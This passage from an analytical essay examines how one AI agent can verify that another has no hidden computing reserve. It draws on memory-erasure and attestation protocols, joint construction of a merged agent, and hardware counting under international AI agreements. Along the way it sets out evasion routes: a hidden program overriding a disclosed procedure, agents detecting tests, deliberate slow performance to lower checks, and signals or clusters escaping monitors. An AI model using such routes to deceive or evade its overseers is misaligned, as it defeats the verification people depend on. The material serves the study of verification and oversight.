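A hidden program can let A deviate from its disclosed procedure without B detecting it. A keeps the disclosed procedure in its reported 64 units, along with everything that produces logs, proofs and replies to tests. The hidden program replaces the procedure's final output with whatever action A prefers, and by the imitation argument B sees no difference. For this to work, A needs enough reserve to hold the hidden program, and it must be able to take the action without B's approval. A referee that accepts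 moves only with proofs would rule out such an action. Undetectable deviations are also impossible if B sees everything that runs, because B could then distinguish any two programs that act differently.

Duclaux and colleagues point out that a player tested only on certain inputs can deviate undetectably on every other input. B's tests can deter A only if A can't tell them from the real interaction. The researchers raise the same concern about AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them. They compare their theorem to Bengt Holmström's principle in the economics of contracts that an additional signal can improve a contract only if it adds information about what the agent did, and another passed capacity test adds no such information, however many A has already passed.

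In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem leaves mutual defection as the only pure outcome. If A discloses DUPOC(k) but secretly defects, as in the earlier example, it gets 3 instead of 2. Duclaux and colleagues also prove a one-sided version, in which a player with undetectable deviations must be playing a best reply even if the other player has none. So if only A has a reserve, A defects. B would then get −1 by cooperating, but it can guarantee itself at least 0 with a program that always defects, so B defects too.

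In the assurance game, mutual cooperation and mutual holding back both remain pure equilibria. If A expects B to cooperate, A has no reason to override its own cooperative procedure. Disclosure no longer changes which outcomes are stable, and the theorem doesn't determine which of the two the agents will reach.

The theorem also assumes that both agents have the payoffs in the table. But B's 30 percent doubt is about a hidden program that will hold back whatever B does, perhaps because it can gain something outside the game. With that much doubt, B holds back, and so does an honest A that expects this, so mutual cooperation between honest agents is no longer an equilibrium.

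### Making disclosure mutual

So far A has been the prover and B the verifier. If each agent tests the other, an honest agent's questions and its reactions to the answers still follow from its procedure and the messages it has received. An agent with a reserve can run the same procedure and behave the same way, so each agent ends the exchange with the same 0.7 it started with.

Hagenbach and colleagues' model already covers mutual disclosure, because all players publicly present their evidence at the same time before acting. Their condition must hold for each player and depends on which messages that player can send. A may learn a great deal about B's program from B's disclosures, but they don't give A a way to certify "at most 64".

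An offer to disclose only if the other agent does might persuade an agent to reveal something that it can prove but prefers to keep private. It would not help an honest A, which is already willing to prove its limit but has no proof.

Honest agents lose out too. Suppose each agent independently has a 70 percent chance of having no reserve. Then in 49 percent of pairs, neither agent has one. These agents could each earn 3 by cooperating, but both hold back and each earn 1.

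Each agent knows its own machine without relying on the other's reports. If B knew that one factory had built both machines to the same design, and that neither owner had added anything since, it could infer A's capacity from its own. But B would have to learn this from someone other than A.

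## Fill the declared capacity so that nothing is left over

Suppose B does learn from someone other than A that A's total capacity is 80 units. A's disclosed program needs 64. B still can't see what A does with the other 16, but it can ask A to use all of them for work with a checkable result. If the work requires all 16 units, A has no capacity left to run a hidden program. Security researchers have developed this idea mainly for small devices that may carry malicious code, and their best protocols come close to proving that a machine holds nothing hidden.

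### Keep the spare capacity busy

B can use up A's spare computing time by setting the same hash puzzles that prove a minimum speed. Say A's machine can make 10 billion attempts per second when it does nothing else, and the disclosed program takes 40 percent of its time. B then demands as many solutions as the remaining 6 billion attempts per second should produce. If a puzzle takes 2^30 attempts on average, that is about 56 solutions every ten seconds.

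A hidden program using 5 percent of the machine's time would reduce A's output by about five solutions in ten seconds, which is within normal random variation. Over an hour, the loss would be about 1,700 out of 20,000, or twelve times the typical fluctuation. So B can catch a program that runs all the time, but a program that only has to change one "cooperate" to "hold back" needs the processor for a tiny fraction of a second, and B would never notice the loss.

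A may also know a faster way to do the work. If it needs only half the attempts B assumes, half of its supposedly busy time is free. The two agents could agree to use standard hardware, which would rule out special-purpose chips but not better algorithms. To rule those out too, B needs a task whose minimum computation has been proved, and such proofs are rare.

If B sets the workload by watching how A performs, A can deliberately work slowly to get a lighter load, and by the imitation argument B can't tell. B can prevent this only by getting A's total capacity from another source, as this example assumes.

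A fully occupied agent also can't respond if a third party attacks it, and may not even notice. A and B might accept this for a few minutes around an important decision, if both are occupied at the same time. For longer periods, the arrangement suits unequal parties better. For example, a feudal lord could give his vassals so much work that they had no time to plot, and protect them in return.

Memory is a better target than time. A hidden program can wait without using the processor, but A has to store it somewhere while it waits. If B can fill every place where A could store the program, B doesn't have to catch it running.

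### Overwrite everything

In 2010 Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed a way to do this for devices such as wireless sensors. In its simplest form, it has two steps:

1. B sends A as many random bits as A's memory can hold, and A writes them over everything that was there.
2. A sends the same bits back.

If A keeps a hidden program of b bits, its remaining memory is b bits too small for the random data. As with the random file in the previous section, A's chance of returning all the data is at most 2^−b, however fast A is. For a 20-byte program, that is less than 1 in 10^48.

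Sending the whole memory back is slow, so in a second version A returns a short digest instead. The digest depends on a key of at least 128 bits, which B sends at the end of its message. A can't start computing the digest until the key arrives, so it has to keep all the other bits until then. This version relies on the digest function being secure as well as on counting.

B can save A more work by asking for a digest of a random sample of its memory blocks. Perito and Tsudik give the example of a device with 640 kilobytes of memory divided into 5,120 blocks. If 51 blocks hold something other than the random data and B samples 512, their formula gives a 99.4 percent chance that B detects the discrepancy. (They print 99.94, apparently a slip.) A hidden program that fits into a single block would escape detection about 90 percent of the time.

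On a real sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the random data took about 59 seconds, and computing the full digest took 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the function. The code that receives the data and computes the digest also needs a place to run, so Perito and Tsudik put it in a small read-only memory, which malicious code can read but not change.

Erasure also removes A's program and records. To restore them, B can encrypt the program A is supposed to run and send the encrypted copy in place of the random bits. Without the key, A can't tell the encrypted program from random data or compress it. After B checks the digest, it sends the key, and A decrypts its new contents. This would require B to store everything A needs, and A to trust B to send the key.

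In return, B would learn something that no proof of execution can show, which is that A's memory contains only what B sent.

B's message is still as long as A's memory. *One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions* (Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2010) shortens the message by using hash functions that have a brief description but need a lot of storage to compute. A machine with storage s can't compute such a function, but one with slightly more can. B sends the description, and A has to clear enough memory to compute the function.

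The proof models memory use as a pebble game. The function is a network of labelled nodes, like the one in a proof of space, and a pebble on a node means that its label is in memory. The player may place a pebble on a node only if all the nodes leading into it have pebbles, and may remove pebbles at any time.

In a pyramid with three nodes at the bottom, two in the middle and one at the top, each upper node depends on the two below it. The player must put pebbles on both middle nodes before reaching the top. When the player places the second of these pebbles, that node, the two below it and the other middle node must all have pebbles, so three pebbles are not enough, but four are. An agent with room for four labels can therefore compute the top label, and one with room for three can't, provided that nobody can predict a label without computing it.

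However, the computation grows with the square of the memory size. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) describes a later protocol by Karvelas and Kiayias whose computation grows much more slowly, but which provably erases only 1/32 of the memory.

### Check the contents without erasing them

Software attestation leaves A's memory in place and checks that it contains what B expects. SWATT, an early scheme published by Seshadri and colleagues in 2004, does this with a timed checksum. B sends a random seed, and A must read its memory in an order that depends on the seed and combine what it reads into a checksum. If A has altered its memory, it needs extra steps to produce the correct checksum, and B looks for the delay.

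B therefore has to know how quickly an honest machine can finish, and whether a cleverer program could be faster. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* reports that researchers found several attacks on SWATT, and calls its checksum and time limits rather ad hoc. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (Trujillo-Rasua, 2019) also notes the objection that a network can add unforeseen delays to such schemes.

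Timing could also help B detect the simulated machine that made its memory-measuring program useless. Suppose a program takes 10 seconds on a certain chip and at least 20 in the fastest known simulation of that chip. If A answers after 10.5 seconds, it probably ran the program directly on the chip. But A might have a faster chip or a better simulator than B knows about.

If B sets the time limit at a theoretical minimum that no program can reach, every honest machine fails, but if B allows more time, it can't be sure that A didn't finish early and do something else. B needs a task for which honest machines run the best possible program.

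Gligor and Woo, in *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally*, published such a task in 2019. Their aim is to show that a machine holds "all and only" the content that the verifier chose. The machine evaluates a polynomial whose coefficients are the words in its memory, mixed with random numbers. Here is a tiny version with three words, 5, 1 and 6, in which only remainders after division by 11 count:

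1. B sends random numbers, from which A works out a mask for each word, here 4, 3 and 2. B also sends a random multiplier, here 2.
2. A compares each word with its mask bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ (the "exclusive or" operation). The results are 1, 2 and 4.
3. A starts with the first result and repeatedly multiplies by 2 and adds the next one. This gives 1 × 2 + 2 = 4 and then 4 × 2 + 4 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1.

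B expects the answer 1. If hidden content had changed the middle word from 1 to 7, the answer would have been 5.

Step 3 is Horner's rule, a standard way to evaluate polynomials. Gligor and Woo analysed it on a detailed model of an ordinary processor, in which every instruction takes one unit of time. If B sends k random numbers for the masks and the polynomial has degree d (one less than the number of words), the honest program needs

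- k + 22 words of working memory;
- (6k − 4) × 6d steps.

They proved that a dishonest machine using less memory or fewer steps has at most a 3/p chance of returning the right answer, where p is the number that takes the place of 11. With 32-bit words, p is about 2 billion, so the chance is less than 1 in 700 million.

Suppose A's machine has 64 kilobytes of memory, or 16,384 words, and k is 16. The calculation needs 38 words of working memory and about 9.04 million steps. At a billion steps per second, B should get the answer after about 9.04 milliseconds, plus the short time it takes to load the random numbers and send the messages.

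B also has to make sure that the calculation covers the whole computer. It has A load the random numbers into every processor register, fill unused memory with constants that B chooses, switch off interrupts and clear the caches. A computer usually contains several small processors, for example in its disk and network controllers, each with its own memory. All of them must run the test at the same time, so that none can do another's work. With 16 such devices and 32-bit words, malicious code has a less than 1 in 8 million chance of surviving one test, and a less than 1 in 70 trillion chance of surviving two.

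In Gligor and Woo's preliminary measurements with k = 64, a board with 512 megabytes of memory took close to 700 seconds. At that rate, a machine with 64 gigabytes would take about 25 hours. Newer processors would be faster, but A could do nothing else while the procedure ran.

### Keep outside helpers away

A second machine could store the random data for A or compute the answer. Most erasure protocols therefore assume isolation, meaning the prover communicates only with the verifier during the test. Perito and Tsudik suggest enforcing this by jamming the device's radio. According to Trujillo-Rasua, jamming doesn't always work and may be illegal on some frequencies.

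*Software-Based Memory Erasure* replaces isolation with a limit on how quickly a helper can respond. After A has filled its memory, B asks for randomly chosen blocks and times each reply. If A is next to B and must answer within a microsecond, a signal can travel at most 300 metres in that time, so any useful helper must be within 150 metres for the signal to get there and back.

The number of timed rounds depends on how much memory B wants to account for. Gil-Pons and colleagues calculate that 71 rounds are enough to guarantee the erasure of 90 percent of an 8-kilobyte memory, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that a cheater succeeds. Three rounds would be enough for 1/32 of the memory, but 99 percent would take hundreds. If A has 64 units, a 90 percent guarantee is not enough, because it leaves 6.4 of them unaccounted for and a hidden program needs only 2.

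Trujillo-Rasua proved, in an abstract model of messages and distances, that no protocol can resist a helper at distance zero, but that a secure protocol exists for any larger distance. *Software-Based Memory Erasure* points out that the protocol he proposed is weaker in a more realistic model, because a prover can adapt its memory as the questions come in.

Isolating a whole data centre means controlling every connection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every wire that carries information in or out of an AI data centre. The taps record fingerprints of the traffic, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any fingerprint. A gateway device removes signals that the fingerprints would miss, such as messages hidden in the timing of the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration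 device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The scheme covers only the wires that have taps, so someone still has to establish that there are no untapped wires.

### Measurements on real devices

Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven erasure protocols on three microcontrollers. The verifier was a laptop about a metre away, connected over Bluetooth. The table shows total times for five of the protocols on two of the devices, each with its fastest hash function.

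| Protocol | Memory erased | Needs isolation | 2 KB on a 25 MHz device | 8 KB on a 48 MHz device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random data and keyed digest | all | yes | 2.9 s | 23.2 s |
| Pebbling, quadratic cost | all | yes | 10.0 s | 1.9 s |
| Pebbling, lower cost | 1/32 | yes | 16.7 s | 1.3 s |
| Random data and timed rounds | 90% | no | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
| Light pebbling and timed rounds | 90% | no | 18.3 s | 7.2 s |

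The first three rows are the protocols of Perito and Tsudik, of Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, and of Karvelas and Kiayias. The last two come from *Software-Based Memory Erasure*.

No protocol was best everywhere. Sending random data was slow on the 48 MHz device because its newer Bluetooth system adds more overhead to each message. The same device has built-in hashing hardware, which made the pebbling protocols fast. The quadratic protocol did surprisingly well because the memories were small.

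These tests measured speed, and none of them erased a whole device. The 25 MHz device has 138 kilobytes of memory, and the protocols erased 2 of them. Its fastest hash function took up almost 23 kilobytes, which the device can't overwrite while that code is running. If malicious code can hide in the space the erasing code needs, the fastest hash function may be a poor choice.

Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, built a system on Gligor and Woo's polynomials. The owner first records a snapshot of a clean machine and measures how long the calculation takes on it. Later, a machine of the same type restores the snapshot and repeats the calculation many times, reading its fast on-chip memory in random order while a separate microcontroller keeps time. Content that doesn't belong to the snapshot has no room in the fast memory. To keep it, the machine must move data to and from slower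 storage on every pass, and the delays add up to at least

number of passes × size of the hidden content / speed of the slower storage.

Suppose A wants to keep a hidden 2-kilobyte program in the same 64-kilobyte memory. If the slower storage transfers 20 megabytes per second, each pass takes at least 0.1 milliseconds longer. B can't detect this in a single pass if its measurements vary by 0.2 milliseconds. But over 100 passes the delay adds up to at least 10 milliseconds, which is 50 times the variation if the variation stays the same. The honest calculation takes 0.904 seconds for 100 passes, so B can set a deadline of 0.906 seconds, which an honest machine will meet and A will miss.

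Doku and Dinda's prototype checked 192 kilobytes with 500 passes in 9.6 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.185 milliseconds. Moving a single word on each pass added about 4 milliseconds if the word went to main memory and about 1 millisecond if it went to a faster area. They ran each case 50 times, and all three detection methods caught every attack. Only one method raised false alarms, in 9 percent of cases. This is a good result for such small changes, although 50 runs without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6 percent.

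The evidence for larger memories is weaker. One pass over the board's 4 gigabytes took about 28 minutes. Doku and Dinda write that an attack changed this time by more than 200 standard deviations, but one of their two statistical tests found no significant difference (p = 0.097), which is hard to reconcile with so large a change.

Reliable timing also takes preparation. The processor must run at a fixed frequency, and other components must be quiet. An overheated chip can slow the calculation by tens of milliseconds, far more than the delays that revealed the attacks. To know what timing to expect, B also needs measurements from a machine of the same type that it already trusts.

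### Memory that A never declared

Gligor and Woo call their result unconditional because it needs no secret keys or trusted chips and puts no limit on the attacker's computing power. But the result assumes that the attacker is remote, though they may control malicious code on the machine. The machine must also match the specification that the verifier uses to calculate the allowed memory and time.

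Gligor argues in *What's Necessary to Establish Malware Freedom Unconditionally?* that two untrusted machines cannot establish that either is free of malware. Malicious code has no known property whose absence a machine could demonstrate, and adding more untrusted machines only makes a larger untrusted system. A and B would therefore need at least one trustworthy machine, and someone would have to verify independently that it is trustworthy.

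If A and B can each rely on their own machines, each can act as the trusted verifier for its own purposes. They would have to take turns, because an agent whose memory is full of the other's random data has no room for a program that checks the other. But B could be a trusted verifier and still not know what hardware A has.

If A reports 64 units and has 80, it can store 64 units of random data, return the correct digest, and keep the hidden program in the other 16. Shorter messages or a different function wouldn't change this, because B calculates from the reported 64 units.

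Timing checks have the same weakness. If the undeclared memory is as fast as the declared memory, the delay that Doku and Dinda measure disappears. If A's processor makes 1.1 billion steps per second instead of the reported billion, it finishes the 9.04 million steps in 8.22 milliseconds and has time for about 900,000 more before the deadline. Timed rounds don't help either, because a reserve inside A's machine is effectively a helper at distance zero. Perito and Tsudik note in a footnote that software attestation is in general impossible on modified hardware.

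The protocols do make B's problem smaller. Instead of finding out what is stored everywhere in A's machine, B needs to know only how fast the hardware is, that it contains less than 66 units of memory, and that A has no outside help.

But B can't get that figure from the test. If B knows about the 64 units only from A's report, a successful erasure proves only that A has at least 64.

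## Anchor the limit in facts both sides can observe

B needs a figure for A's total capacity that doesn't come from A. B could help build the machine that will act, and so see every part that goes into it. Or B could count A's hardware from outside, using factory records, inspections and satellite photographs. Writers on cooperation between AIs have mostly discussed joint construction, while arms-control researchers have worked on counting hardware.

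### Build a new agent together

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares the drawbacks of two ways companies can cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder for the owners to keep managers working in their interest. Dai suggests that merging might suit two AIs much better, because they could create a third AI to act for both. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* predicts that AIs will coordinate more easily than people can, for example by combining their utility functions, the scores by which each ranks outcomes.

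Dai and others later discussed the idea on internet forums, where a procedure emerged:

1. A and B bargain over the program of a new agent, J.
2. They build J in a place that both can watch, and each checks that J runs the agreed program.
3. Each transfers its resources to J.
4. A and B shut down, and J acts for both.

In another version, each agent rebuilds itself from scratch while the other watches. They remain two agents, but each knows what the other runs. Participants thought the two versions could achieve the same things, since both need a way to build a machine so that both sides are sure what it is.

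When one participant asked for a rigorous model, another described a game with an imaginary construction service. Each player sends the service a program, and the service builds one machine for each different program. Each player then decides whether to transfer its resources to a machine, which will make that player's move. Finally, the machines and any players who kept their resources play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

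Suppose A and B both send the program J, which cooperates if both have transferred their resources to it and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, there are two cases to consider:

- If both transfer, J makes both moves and each player gets 2.
- If A keeps its resources, or gives them to a machine with a different program, J makes only B's move and defects. A then gets at most 0.

The same holds for B, so neither gains by deviating. This is Tennenholtz's copy test with a construction site instead of a shared computer.

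### Make the transfer safe

J could also be designed so that neither agent loses by transferring its resources. If only one agent transfers, J does exactly what that agent would have done by itself. J carries out the joint plan only when it has both agents' resources.

In the assurance game, this means B no longer needs to be 80 percent sure that A will transfer its resources, just as when a referee cancels both moves if one is missing. If both agents would hold back on their own, B gets 1 by keeping its resources. Transferring them gets B 3 if A transfers too, and still 1 if A doesn't.

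Timing is harder when each agent rebuilds itself, because one has to go first. The first could promise to cooperate only if the other finishes rebuilding too. One participant objected that each side would still have to see the other irrevocably hand over its authority, and doubted that both could do so at once. A single joint agent makes this easier, because it can check that it has both sets of resources before using either.

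The agents could also transfer their resources gradually. If each hands over one unit at a time, neither can get more than one unit ahead. But some resources can't be split, such as privileges granted by third parties.

### What A might keep back

All this assumes that A's resources are known. Suppose A has 80 units, transfers 64 and keeps 16. J receives everything it expects from A, so it cooperates, but the remaining 16 units can run a hidden program that acts against B. A also might not shut down, as noted earlier. Software can copy itself, so B can't tell from seeing one machine turn off whether a copy is running elsewhere.

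A defender of joint construction replied that if B inspects A on A's own premises, A controls the surroundings and has a strong incentive to deceive B. On neutral ground, neither side controls the surroundings, and both have less to fear from spying. The defender added that the old agents wouldn't need to shut down, because the joint agent would outcompete them.

Neutral ground gives B an outside premise about J, but not about the 16 units A never brought to the site. The argument about competition doesn't help much either, because a hidden program that needs to strike only once doesn't have to outcompete anyone.

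In the construction game, merging is an equilibrium if the service builds exactly what the players ask for and everyone can see whether each transfer is complete. The forum participants admitted that they were assuming the necessary technology exists. To know that A's transfer is complete, B must already know that A had no more than 64 units, so B still needs an upper bound on A's units.

### Parts that neither side can fully check

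Even B's knowledge of J is less secure than the procedure suggests, because whoever makes J's processors could sabotage them. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a type of sabotage that changes the chemical impurities in a chip's silicon. It adds no components and leaves the layout unchanged, so inspectors would be very unlikely to find it even with an electron microscope.

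The closest real-world test of joint construction comes from nuclear arms control, where researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust. By Cankaya's account, they failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips. One system, CIVET, ran jointly developed software on simple hardware to analyse radiation from warheads, and gave inspectors only a "go" or "no go" answer. J would have to manage two agents' resources, which is far more complicated.

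Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, recommends that each side bring a computer it trusts, and that both largely give up on processors trusted by both sides. The two computers receive the same inputs, and no result leaves unless their outputs match. A and B could run J this way. Sabotage in A's computer could then stop J from acting, but couldn't make J act against B unless B's computer made the same error.

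### Four things to check

The most developed work on counting hardware concerns possible agreements between states about AI. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal, combined re-running logged training with tracking chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 working paper from the research organisation RAND, set out a broader framework adapted from one used by the IAEA. Under this framework, each state declares its large computing clusters and what it does with them. The verifier then checks four claims, each of which has a counterpart for A and B.

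| Claim by the state | Counterpart for A and B |
|---|---|
| The declared work happened as described | A ran the program it disclosed |
| The declared work follows the rules | That program is cooperative |
| The declared clusters did no other large-scale work | The machine B has seen runs nothing else |
| There are no undeclared large clusters | A has no other machine |

A cheating state will choose the violation that the verifier is least likely to detect. If three of the four checks would catch 95, 95 and 90 percent of violations, but the check for hidden clusters would catch only 20 percent, the state will hide a cluster. The state could also split a violation between a known cluster and a hidden one, so that each part is too small to count. To counter this, the paper suggests lowering the threshold for each check, for example by half.

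The framework counts AI chips because electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up too little space to find. It applies only to work that would occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months, since anything much smaller could be hidden within the margins of error.

### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six sources of evidence, which it calls layers. Each is supposed to cover all four checks, so the others can compensate if one fails.

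| Layer | Evidence it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the chips' work | The state may be able to tamper with them |
| Network taps | Data sent between chips | The best taps need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Signs of more work than declared | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
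| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages | Other states can't easily check the findings |

Taps and sensors can't detect a cluster they aren't connected to, so a verifier using those two layers would also track chips from the factory until their destruction and inspect a random sample to confirm where they are. Another option is to make chips or servers that run only approved work, which would make a hidden cluster useless for violations.

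Security features would give the clearest view of what a chip does, but their record is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Hardware flaws are also hard to fix after manufacture, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Sensors have a different problem, which is that a chip's power use doesn't reveal how much work it did. Depending on the task and the software, a chip may achieve anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of its theoretical speed. Suppose the readings from two servers each have two possible explanations:

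- Server 1 did 100 operations of job X or 200 of job Y.
- Server 2 did 200 operations of job X or 100 of job Y.

A declares 100 operations of each job, which fits the readings. If the servers did 200 of each, half of their work is secret. The verifier can counter this by requiring A to assign each job to the servers that do it most efficiently, but the verifier has to know which servers those are.

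The layers that rely on people could start soonest. Published credits list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and any of them might report a violation. To protect whistleblowers, the paper proposes sending many employees on regular visits to an office that the verifier secures, so that a visit by itself arouses no suspicion. It also warns that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs, in which case a state could carry out a violation with a small, carefully chosen group.

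The technical layers need more research before states can rely on them. Until then, according to the paper, a determined state could probably get around them.

### Monitoring without a chip that both sides trust

Cankaya's system overview is a working draft of a more specific design, which uses the fingerprinting taps from the previous section. It assumes the worst case, in which each state colludes with all its own companies. Take A as the state with the data centre and B as the verifier:

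1. B installs taps on the cables that connect groups of A's AI servers to the outside. A group may contain a few hundred AI chips. A splitter in the optical fibre gives A a copy of every fingerprint that goes to B, so A can check that the taps send nothing else.
2. A keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it, along with a list of what each batch contains.
3. Later, B picks fingerprints at random. A feeds the matching traffic into an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre.
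4. At least three computers there check the traffic against the fingerprints, re-run the work and test whether it followed the rules. A trusts one of them, B trusts another, and a third party trusts the third.
5. The result leaves only if the computers agree. Both sides see the same result.

Both sides need to inspect only simple parts that process no digital information. The simplest splitter, for example, consists of two fused strands of glass that an inspector can examine under a microscope. Confidential data never leaves A's site.

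B's trusted computer may be too simple to re-run a large AI model, but it can delegate the work to a fast computer that B doesn't trust. It sends the fast computer the inputs but not the answer A claimed, so the fast computer has to do the calculation and can't just copy A's answer.

B could also add the memory-filling tests from the previous section. Cankaya estimates that testing a group of servers this way would take tens of minutes for their working memory and hours for their drives. A server reads its own memory in roughly 0.1 microseconds but needs 1 to 2 microseconds to fetch data from another server. B should be able to tell from this difference where the data is, though Cankaya knows of no demonstration over a network.

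### How much could escape the monitoring

The design needs few checks. If B examines 3,000 random samples and finds no violation, it can be 95 percent confident that violations make up at most 0.1 percent of the recorded work, however large the data centre is.

Cankaya also considers replacing the isolated computers with succinct proofs that keep A's data secret. In one example, a data centre with 200,000 processors handles 17 billion requests a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. A hundred processors could generate proofs for about 11,000 of these requests each day. If every proof succeeds, B can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, the same number of proofs would take about ten times as many processors.

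That small percentage still allows nearly 4.8 million violations a day, which is the output of 56 processors if all requests take the same amount of work. This may be tolerable in a treaty about large-scale AI, but a hidden program needs only one violation to change A's final move.

Cankaya expects the risk of discovery to deter cheating, because a state that wants to stay hidden has to succeed every time. Return to the hidden program that raises A's payoff from 3 to 4 by attacking B after both have cooperated. Suppose B finds it in advance with probability d, in which case both hold back and get 1. A's expected payoff from cheating is then

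4(1 − d) + d = 4 − 3d.

This is less than 3 when d is above one third, so even unreliable detection can be enough if A has these payoffs. Deterrence is weaker if A can blame a discrepancy on a malfunction. B can't treat every discrepancy as cheating, since some will come from faulty software or cosmic rays that flip a bit. The draft leaves open how the two sides would tell malfunctions from cheating. Attackers can also practise in secret on a copy of the monitoring system.

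Information may bypass the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping such channels below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At 1 kilobit per second, A could still move about 11 megabytes a day, which is far too little to copy a large AI model but more than enough to send an instruction to hold back.

Some of the equipment doesn't exist yet. The gateway that removes hidden signals from the traffic needs fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram, but the most advanced version so far runs on a programmable switch. The draft also doesn't specify how to install the whole system securely.

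An even larger gap is that B learns nothing from the taps about a data centre it has never heard of. Cankaya and colleagues say in their related paper on taps that preventing undeclared computing is outside its scope.

### Chips that nobody declared

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine what it would take to close this gap. They are optimistic about new chips because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one essential type of machine. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and states could stop production if tracking failed.

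Chips already in circulation are harder to find. But the factories' output gives B a total that doesn't depend on A's word, so B can calculate

A's undeclared chips ≤ chips produced − chips accounted for.

The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million of the remaining 4.5 million. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

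This is the kind of outside premise B has been missing, but it is very imprecise. Suppose a state declares 3 million chips and could have another million. On the scale of the earlier example, A has reported 64 units and might have 85, but B needs to know that A has less than 66. The bound also depends on the production figure. If that figure is 1 percent too low, another 200,000 chips could be unaccounted for. B could also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities.

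The alternative is to search for the buildings. The table gives a cluster's size as the number of H100 chips with equal computing power.

| Size in H100s | Power use | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Unusually large cooling equipment for the size of the building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Coolers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

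In one test, a program that searches satellite images for data centres found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Electricity records don't help much with small sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a cluster of 100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

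A state can also improve its chances of hiding a cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. A state might hide a cluster underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether such sites could be detected, and considers searching for them by heat, sound and sight. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that few companies know how to build them, so a state that hires one creates more potential whistleblowers.

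Some proposed agreements would need far better detection. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would start monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100s. A cluster 600 times that size could still be too small for satellites to pick out reliably. The paper also proposes interviewing people such as equipment suppliers and the technicians who install cooling systems. It predicts that whistleblowers would come forward, because states would sign such an agreement only if many people were already worried about AI.

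The problem will get harder as better algorithms allow smaller clusters to do the same work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says it is probably impossible to prevent violations indefinitely. It proposes a more modest goal, which is to oversee the most advanced systems long enough for states to prepare defences before others can build such systems.

### Choosing between the two approaches

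| | Joint construction | Counting hardware |
|---|---|---|
| B must observe | The building of J, A's transfer and A's shutdown | Factories, shipments, declared sites and signs of hidden ones |
| B must trust | Its own instruments, and either J's parts or a second computer that checks them | Production records, inspectors and informants |
| A must reveal | The agreed program and the resources it transfers | The location of its chips and, to isolated computers, samples of its work |
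| Reserve that B could miss | Anything A didn't bring | Up to about a million AI chips on current figures, and any number of ordinary computers |

Counting hardware sets a limit, though it may be a loose one, and B needs a limit to know whether A has transferred everything to J. If A and B want to merge, they should therefore count hardware first. Counting also commits A to less than a transfer does, because A can withdraw from an inspection agreement but may be unable to recover resources it has given to J.

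The states in these proposals worry about training and running advanced AI on thousands of chips for months, so they can overlook a few hundred. A hidden program that overrides a single "cooperate" would need far less computing power than one AI chip provides. It could run on an ordinary laptop, and Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis leaves out ordinary processors and consumer graphics chips. If a program that small could hurt B, no existing method of counting would establish the upper bound B needs.

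## Exchange disclosures and act on the doubt that remains

B can't rule out every laptop that A might own, but in the assurance game each agent should cooperate once it is 80 percent sure that the other will. Whether they reach that threshold depends on what evidence they collect and how they exchange it.

### Who goes first

Disclosing first can be dangerous. If A lets B's inspectors in, they learn how much hardware A has, but also where it is and how to attack it. If B then keeps A's inspectors out, A is worse off than before.

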